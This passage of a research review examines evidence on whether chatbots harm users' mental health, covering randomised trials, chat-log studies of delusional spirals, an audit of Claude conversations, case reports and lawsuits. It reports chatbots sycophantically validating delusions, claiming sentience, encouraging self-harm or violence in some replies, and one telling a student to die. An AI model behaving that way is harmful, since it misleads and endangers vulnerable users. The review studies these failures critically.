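The trial closest to a test of contempt compared friendly and cold versions of a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to produce five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and sought friendship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

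Warmer versions of the chatbot made users more attached to it. On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warmer versions felt about 10 points better understood than users of the colder ones and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their mood after each conversation was about 2.5 points better, though this advantage shrank over the month. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

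After four weeks, warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude effects of the size that researchers usually call small.

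Comparing warm with cold models would miss any harm that both caused equally. To check for such harm, the researchers followed 1,506 other people who had only one conversation. The people who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as this group, and those who discussed politics for a month ended up with slightly better emotional health. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation and month-long studies.

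One result suggests that a cold chatbot can hurt users' feelings. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions. People who chose to say goodbye may have been unusually attached, and the study measured only a passing feeling.

A chatbot's pessimism can also lower people's mood. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people discuss a charity with chatbots that differed in optimism, authority and style of reasoning. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards and trusted it less, yet they tended to donate more. The study covered a single session, and the pessimism was about a charitable cause. A chatbot that was pessimistic about the user's own prospects might have a stronger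 effect, or people might dismiss it because they trusted it less.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three ways of talking with one of three kinds of topic.

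- The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more emotionally engaging voice.
- People discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier (β = 0.03), socialised less (β = −0.05) and were more dependent on it (β = 0.10), after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels of each. A β is the estimated change in an outcome associated with a change in one factor, with the other factors in the analysis held constant.

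However, participants chose how long to talk, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove the effect of a bad second week, for example. "Heavy" use is also relative here, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

The results of the randomised comparisons were less alarming and less consistent. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among those who talked longest. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (β = 0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (β = −0.06). These analyses adjusted for time spent, which differed between the conditions, so random assignment does not fully protect them from confounding.

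Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but so did time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

The trial mostly varied how people used the chatbot. It came closest to testing attitude when it compared the two voices, because the engaging one had instructions to be more responsive and expressive in both what it said and how it sounded. Its users were about as lonely as those with the neutral voice. Both voices were polite, so the trial provides no evidence about the effects of contempt.

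*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses data from the same 28 days to examine whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. It concludes that emotional support from AI is better only for people who choose it, but shifts preferences even among those who don't. If so, trials that assign people to emotional conversations may underestimate how much willing users benefit.

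### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the amount of use more directly, by taking the chatbot away. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid 306, chosen at random, to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of common AI services.

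Loneliness fell more in the group that stopped for two weeks (β = −0.10 standard deviations, *p* = 0.03), enough that the average person in that group would be less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had stopped also reported meeting more people in person and feeling more supported. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

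The effect is small enough that flaws in the trial could matter. The researchers planned a sample that could reliably detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of those who stopped for two weeks. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.

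If the effect is real, it most likely arose because the assistants had been displacing contact with other people. Most participants (84%) used assistants most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without an assistant, some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. The difference in daily social contact between the groups grew over the two weeks. An assistant without any contempt would displace just as many of these conversations.

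The lack of a change in mood also counts against absorbed attitudes as the cause. If users had been suffering from regular condescension, their mood should have improved once it stopped, not just their loneliness. This inference rests on a null result, and a few users who had been treated with contempt could have improved without affecting the average.

Sycophancy might still explain a small part of the effect. In an exploratory analysis, greater satisfaction with social life accounted for more of the fall in loneliness than extra time with people did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot lowers this kind of satisfaction, so removing the chatbot could raise it. The deactivation trial removed the chatbot's attitude, its usefulness and the time it took up all at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

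The trial also casts some doubt on the usual reading of the MIT and OpenAI results, which is that longer daily use makes people lonelier. If that were true, the people who used AI for longest each day should have gained most from stopping, but the effect of stopping did not depend on daily use (β = 0.002). That effect was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had stopped asking others for help.

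### Trials that found a benefit or no effect

Some chatbots improve people's mood, especially those built for that purpose. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) is a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness based on dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that trains people to manage strong emotions. Over 30 days, the average daily change in users' self-reported mood was 0.89 points with this chatbot, 0.71 with an ordinary chatbot and 0.30 with a website. Average mood rose on about 66% of the days with data for the specialised chatbot, 54% for the ordinary one and 41% for the website.

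The pilot compared different tools, so it does not show that a kind attitude produced the gain. The figures are also descriptive, and people who find a tool helpful are more likely to return and record their mood. But the ordinary chatbot also did better than the website, whereas one would expect the opposite if using a language model generally made people feel worse.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika, a popular chatbot that people use as a friend or partner, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a larger influence on their relationships, but this is a correlation, and the measure did not distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

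That trial varied people's use of Replika, not the chatbot's attitude. With about 90 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores. Its results make a large benefit or harm from three weeks of Replika use unlikely.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had British participants talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Of these participants, 75% later said they had followed its advice. But according to a summary of the trial, the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

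An average conversation about a personal problem seems to do no lasting damage, but the woman in the flatmate case would probably act on what the chatbot told her. If she reassured her flatmates that she was safe, they might come to think of her as dangerous, and a questionnaire about her own well-being might not detect that harm.

Other design choices have mattered less than expected. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, and varied whether the chatbot had information about them. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a pilot study of an exercise coach in which participants rated the version without added empathy as more enjoyable and satisfying. Participants could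 see any of the versions as friendly, so users may hardly notice a difference in warmth that is obvious to a developer.

Null results from such trials are limited because researchers try to protect participants. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in their pilot that the model was escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. This was responsible, but it means the trial tested a safer chatbot than the one they started with.

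### The missing trial

To find out whether a model's contempt harms its users, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models that differ only in attitude and follow them for months. Each existing trial has only part of that design.

| Trial | What differed between groups | Did the model's attitude differ? | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval or disapproval; tone or label | Yes | One session |
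| Genç and colleagues | Optimism, authority, reasoning | Yes | One session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreement, neutrality, challenge or no AI | Yes | Three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic, memory | Yes | Four weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, topic | Slightly, between the voices | Four weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Knowledge of the user | No | Five days |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | No | Three weeks |
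| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | No | Two weeks of abstinence |

Kirk and colleagues came closest, but their coldest model was distant rather than contemptuous. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) used a more hostile chatbot, which made snarky comments and showed little interest in the user. Its preliminary study measured how people perceived the chatbot after reading its conversation with somebody else.

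In the missing trial, people with schizophrenia might use either a condescending or a respectful version of the same assistant for six months. Researchers would measure their self-esteem, distress and agreement with stereotypes at the start, every month, and some months after the trial ended. They would also record whether participants stayed in treatment and kept seeing friends.

Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups,

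people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 would therefore take about 400 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600, or 2,000 if a fifth dropped out. Rare but severe reactions are harder to detect. If contempt raised the share of people with severe distress from 2.3% to 3.6%, researchers would need roughly 2,650 people in each group for the same chance of detecting the increase.

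Researchers could remove condescension from an assistant that people already use, rather than expose thousands of patients to months of added contempt. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot in a similar way, by having a second pass of the model strip approving language from each reply. Here, the second pass could rewrite condescending sentences for half of the users and leave the advice intact. Any improvement in that half would show how much harm the ordinary assistant had been doing.

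## Chat logs and case reports of harm

Some severe reactions are too rare for trials to detect. The evidence on them comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them, doctors' reports on patients, and companies' records of conversations. Some of these people suffered badly, and one of the 19 users in the most detailed study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. In most documented cases, the chatbot agreed with the user, often enthusiastically, and few involved contempt for the user.

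### Sequence, frequency and cause

A chat log records what both sides wrote and in what order. It can prove that a chatbot told a user his delusion was true before he acted on it. A case report adds what doctors observed, including the diagnosis and other possible causes such as drugs or lack of sleep. A single good case can refute the claim that something never happens.

Chat logs and case reports don't show how often chatbots harm their users, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm. It is also hard to tell whether a person who became ill would have done so anyway. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first episode of psychosis each year, losing touch with reality and often having delusions or hallucinations. Among 100 million adult chatbot users, that would be 20,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would probably tell a chatbot about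 their ideas as they became ill, and their logs would look alarming.

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio and television later gave delusions new content without necessarily causing them. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to what the person believes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

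### Nineteen users and their logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The participants were recruited through a public call for volunteers, journalists who had investigated their stories, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

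The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Google's Gemini 3 then applied the codes to every message. On a test sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
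| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot says that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. Chatbots typically rephrased a user's idea, praised it as unique and then said it would have enormous consequences. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

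The paper reports sycophancy, counting all six of its codes together, in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. Either figure is high, but the category is broad and includes restating what someone has said, which a good listener also does. The study had no comparison group, so its results don't show how often chatbots behave this way with users who stay well.

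The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings after about 66% of these messages, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts toward others in 82 messages, and chatbots discouraged violence after only 17% of them. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged violence.

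Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such talk may keep people engaged, or people who are already deeply engaged may be more likely to talk that way.

The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study would not have included someone who was humiliated by a chatbot but never became delusional. The study shows in detail what delusional conversations look like, but it can't show what share of all psychological harm from chatbots involves delusions.

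### How a user and a chatbot might reinforce each other

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Technological folie à deux* that such conversations arise from a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable because people rewarded agreement during its post-training. People tend to favour information that fits their beliefs, and this user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable and impartial companion. He returns with a stronger version of the suspicion. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, including that stronger version and its own earlier agreement. If he also withdraws from other people, nobody is left to contradict him.

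The researchers think people with a mental illness are at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, and many are isolated. The researchers also mention that models pick up psychiatric stigma and racial prejudice from pretraining text, but the feedback loop can occur without either.

Dohnány and colleagues tested their proposal by running more than 300 simulated conversations about a troubling event at work, with GPT-4o mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot can follow a paranoid user's lead, but a language model playing a user is poor evidence of how a person would respond. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

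The name comes from a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison attributes psychosis to the machine. In the classic description, one person is psychotic and passes the delusion to another, whereas a chatbot has no illness to pass on. The objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't affect the mechanism, which needs only a chatbot that writes as if it agreed.

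Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in real logs, using nearly the same set of messages as Moore and colleagues. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much such a message raised the odds that later ones would do the same, and how quickly that influence faded:

influence remaining after *n* turns = β × (½)^(*n* ÷ half-life)

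Here β is the initial strength, and the influences of successive messages add up. If a new delusional message arrives before the influence of the last one has faded, the total grows.

| Influence | β | Half-life, in turns | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

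The averages are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.38 means that the chatbot's earlier messages raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half, and 1.09 means that they roughly tripled the odds of another from the chatbot. Users strongly influenced chatbots, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep a delusion going. This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it.

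A version of the model in which chatbots did not influence users fitted the logs clearly worse. This is consistent with the loop being real, but it doesn't prove that chatbots changed users' beliefs. A manic episode that worsened over several sleepless nights could make a user's messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies would then predict the user's later messages without causing them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An experiment would solve it, but deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical.

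### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, used a much larger and less selective sample of 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

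Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. For beliefs, the potential would be mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

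| What might be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for false beliefs. The researchers estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. If moderate cases are included, some distortion was possible in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

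In the worst cases, Claude told users that they really were under surveillance or had a divine mission, using words like "CONFIRMED". Some users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings were above average even when a user had apparently adopted a false belief, but below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that misleads people. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that more than half of users would rather continue with a sycophantic chatbot. But people who want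 confirmation may give more positive ratings in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical answer.

These rates are the best available estimate of how common the problem is, but they are rough. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers saw single conversations and could not follow users over time, so they probably missed many people who came to regret what they had done. But the rates count potential for distortion, which does not always lead to harm. For example, someone who asks whether a partner's behaviour is abusive may get a confident answer that is also correct. The study did not measure distress or illness.

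### Different models, different interfaces

How readily a chatbot encourages delusions depends a good deal on the model and service. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the connection that programmers use. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply.

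Kirgis and colleagues found that on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice, weighted by strength. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. Through the API, GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as on the website, while GPT-5 produced slightly less. GPT-4o also recommended outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. Most researchers test models through the API, so their results may overstate or understate the harmful behaviour users encounter. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

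Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two assistants' grades for individual turns agreed only moderately. Still, the web text alone is unlikely to explain differences this large, because OpenAI presumably supplied the same model through both interfaces. Instructions, filters or other settings must then account for much of the gap. The company could probably reduce the behaviour without removing anything from its pretraining data.

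### New illness or existing illness

Clinicians disagree about whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic. Many suspect that chatbots mostly worsen an illness that someone already has or is about to develop. Kevin Caridad, a psychotherapist who has advised AI companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that AI probably does not create new conditions but can trigger one that is already developing.

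Several case reports fit this view. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause.

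Other cases are harder to classify. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chatbot's claims came before the crisis, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so a physical illness may have contributed. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* describes a patient who, after long conversations with a chatbot, became convinced that it could help her reach a dead loved one.

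The largest set of medical records gives some reason to doubt that chatbots only worsen existing illness. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a search through the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Cases linked to AI were rare, and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) puts their share of the cases at 61%. These patients were not relapsing, but they may have been predisposed to psychosis, and long nights with a chatbot can be an early symptom as well as a cause. First episodes also tend to occur in young people, who may use chatbots more and whose doctors may question them more closely about their habits.

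For most of the cases in the news, nobody can tell whether a chatbot caused the harm. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that researchers acknowledge they cannot tell which of these people already had risk factors for psychosis. Headlines often suggest causation anyway. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, covers a paper that links emotional relationships with chatbots to worse symptoms and self-harm, under a headline in which chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm.

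Worsening an illness is also a serious harm. Mehta and colleagues point out that many healthy people have mildly delusional ideas, and that clinicians worry when someone becomes preoccupied with an idea, certain of it and distressed by it. If a chatbot turns a predisposed person's passing suspicion into a fixed conviction, that person may lose a job or a marriage they would otherwise have kept.

### Lawsuits

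Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits that two advocacy groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Kirgis and colleagues cite a legal filing in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide. The filing alleges that OpenAI's document on GPT-5 shows badly inadequate testing for behaviour that could lead to such tragedies. According to the same paper, AI companies say they are trying to curb this behaviour, and they tend to treat the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. Moore and colleagues report that OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT in August 2025, including referrals to crisis hotlines and human review when a user's messages indicate a risk of physical harm. A complaint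 gives one side's account, so these suits are not yet evidence that ChatGPT caused the injuries. Like the case reports, they mostly accuse the chatbot of encouraging users rather than expressing contempt for them.

### Agreement, contempt and hopelessness

Agreement with the user is the attitude that recurs in nearly all of this evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude might distort a user's beliefs, while outright fabrication was rare. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which chatbots were empathic, encouraged reliance and validated harmful beliefs. If the woman with schizophrenia began to suspect her flatmates were spying on her, a chatbot that agreed might do her far more damage than one that condescended.

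Contempt in the logs is usually aimed at someone other than the user. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude called people in users' lives or in public life "pathetic" or "monsters", typically after the user had asked it to take sides. One chatbot in the logs of Moore and colleagues endorsed a user's wish for revenge on an AI company. Such replies could harm the user's relationships or endanger other people, but the chatbot was siding with the user.

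Few cases begin with hostility from the chatbot. In the clearest example, Gemini told a student to die, but no published case report appears to attribute a lasting illness to that reply. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also became hostile to users. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the disturbing material in Bing's best-known conversation appeared late, which is consistent with Microsoft's explanation that long exchanges could confuse the model.

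Hopelessness is a more plausible candidate, because a bleak answer can sound like honest medical advice. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* also cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT's clinical uses, which lists pessimistic prognoses among the model's faults. A woman who asks whether people with schizophrenia recover might give up on treatment if the answer is needlessly grim. The review is evidence that a model can give such answers, but it evaluated ChatGPT's performance and did not follow patients who had acted on what it told them.

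The lack of such cases is moderately good evidence that contempt from chatbots rarely causes breakdowns, since people who had one would have had reason to contact a journalist or a lawyer. It is much weaker evidence about milder harm, because someone whose confidence slowly declined after months of polite condescension might never connect the two and would be unlikely to join a support group.

Researchers have also not looked very hard for contempt for the user or hopelessness in chatbots' messages. None of the 28 codes that Moore and colleagues used covers either. They chose the codes after reading the logs, so neither can have been a prominent theme, but nobody counted how often they appeared. Their figures on suicidal thoughts cover only what chatbots wrote after a user had raised the subject, so the figures would miss a case in which the chatbot expressed hopelessness first. Mehta and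 colleagues' method could find such cases if someone labelled the messages for contempt and hopelessness as well as for delusion.

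## The argument that the harm is speculative

In August 2026, Diel, Torous and colleagues reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and judged that the conceptual work on such harms "remains speculative". At a conference that October, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said of chatbots' psychological effects that "we are in a public health emergency", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

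Hashad also said that not even the companies understand the damage their products can do. If so, nobody can yet know that the damage is an emergency. But ignorance about a product with hundreds of millions of users may itself be a reason for urgency. Much of the dispute is about how to act when evidence is missing.

### Three meanings of the charge

A critic who calls the harm speculative may mean that nobody has looked for it, that the evidence is about something else, or that researchers looked and found little. Only the third is a reason to think the harm is small. Researchers can address the first complaint by running an experiment and the second by reading existing work more carefully.

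Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles. Their main complaint is that the causal link between bad answers and users' mental health "remains unresearched". Thirty-two of the articles were conceptual, and 12 of those listed bias and discrimination as a risk. Another 29 presented research on using chatbots for mental health support, but 18 of these tested models on standard cases, such as invented messages from patients, with no users who could be harmed.

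People who are alarmed about chatbots often cite evidence that doesn't show chatbots cause harm. RAND's commentary *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about a fifth of young people were asking chatbots for mental health advice, up from about an eighth a year earlier, and adds that this "should end any illusion that this is a speculative problem". But the figure shows how many young people a bad answer could reach, not how many it has harmed. OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress doesn't establish harm either, since many of them may have turned to the chatbot because they were already distressed.

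The three complaints apply to different links in the chain from training text to psychological harm.

| Link | Complaint that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training text carries an attitude | None | Stigmatising text is easy to find |
| The model acquires it | Evidence concerns something else | Experiments used small models, and mostly attitudes to AI, politics or the self |
| The model expresses it to ordinary users | Nobody has looked at how often | Audits find stereotypes but rarely know what users ask |
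| Users' views change | Evidence concerns something else | Most experiments used a slant that researchers had added |
| Users' feelings change | Nobody has looked at unsolicited contempt | The one study of contemptuous chatbot text had people provoke it |
| The change is bad enough to count as harm | Nobody has looked at contempt; little found for coldness | Four weeks with a cold chatbot did not measurably worsen emotional health |

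Both sides sometimes treat evidence for one link in the causal chain as evidence for another. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, a paper in a psychiatry and law journal, calls stigma in models "uniquely pernicious" because users, especially children, see chatbots as moral and trustworthy. Models express stigma in tests, and many users trust them, but whether trusting users adopt the stigma would have to be tested separately. Three American psychiatrists, Allen Frances, Charles Reynolds and George Alexopoulos, warn that chatbots "infer and confirm, but do not correct" (ICT&health's *Psychiatrists* (2025)). Their warning is well supported, but it concerns chatbots agreeing with users rather than showing contempt for them.

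### Slow effects and short experiments

People who believe in the harm can explain a null result by saying that the effect is too slow for a short experiment to detect. Wang and colleagues, who criticised other fairness researchers for presuming harm, gave this explanation for their own null result on beliefs and recommended long-term observational studies.

This is reasonable, since few people learn a prejudice in ten minutes. Longer trials don't rule out slow effects either. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the data were consistent with warm and cold chatbots differing by up to 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on emotional health. If the difference grew by that much every four weeks, it would reach 0.65 standard deviations after a year. That probably overstates the effect, because people get used to things and can stop using a chatbot they dislike.

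But defenders of the claim could give the same reply to any null result. To keep the claim testable, they would have to say in advance how large the effect should be and how long it should take to appear. Cause and effect are also harder to separate in observational studies. Diel and colleagues describe one that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A single survey would have shown only a correlation, and many readers would have concluded that the chatbots were the cause.

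### The criticism of "Stochastic Parrots"

The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues drew criticism as soon as its final version appeared. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of it and did not dispute that biased models could do harm. He objected that the paper presented a political view of how models should behave as if no other view were possible.

Goldberg started from the premise that one can reasonably want a model to reflect language as people use it, rather than the world as its makers think it should be. People use slurs and slights, so a faithful model has to include them. A model trained on text without slurs could not recognise one when screening a text, help a scholar study past prejudice, or write a convincing villain. He therefore thought that developers should usually restrict such language in the application, case by case, rather than in the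 model itself.

The later experiment by Li and colleagues supports part of this, since some exposure to abusive text made a model easier to detoxify. However, a model can represent an attitude without expressing it to someone who wants advice. The woman with schizophrenia who asks what to tell her flatmates gains nothing from an answer that faithfully reproduces popular fears about her. A commenter on Goldberg's piece also pointed out that web text is not a faithful sample of human language, and that models can amplify its biases.

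Another commenter said that the paper had never made the recommendations Goldberg argued against. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), Bender called the charge of one-sidedness surprising. She had noted that most work celebrating these models covers their benefits at length and possible harm relatively little. That explains the paper's emphasis, but the experiments on readers are still missing. Those experiments wouldn't settle Goldberg's objection either, because it is about what models are for.

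### How much proof to ask for

The debate over chatbot addiction shows how much the answer can depend on the standard of proof. Diel and colleagues report that researchers often measure dependence on AI with questionnaires adapted from social media or smartphone research. Some of the newer questionnaires may not separate emotional dependence from practical reliance. In one study, 76% of 1,000 users counted as lightly to moderately dependent.

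*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a meaningful concept. According to a news summary, Bursa's *Study*, the paper examined earlier studies and found no solid evidence of a clinical addiction. Under a strict standard, heavy use and a high questionnaire score are not enough, and researchers would have to show that people suffer serious consequences or can no longer function normally. Shen (2026) notes that critics find too little evidence of either. Shen agrees that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as an illness, but warns that real problems could then go undiagnosed. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues) found that studies had multiplied without a common framework.

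A similarly strict standard for psychological harm would require evidence that people became lastingly worse off because of contempt a model had absorbed, for example by abandoning treatment. Nobody has produced such evidence. A looser standard would count a bad feeling during a session as harm, and some participants in the studies by Wenzel et al. and Kim et al. meet it.

The right standard of evidence depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A mistaken diagnosis can lead to stigma and needless treatment, so doctors should ask for strong evidence. A developer who removes a condescending sentence that would have harmed no one does very little damage.

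### Multiplying the links

People often dismiss a long causal story by arguing that every step is uncertain, so the whole is improbable. The figures in the following example are made up for illustration.

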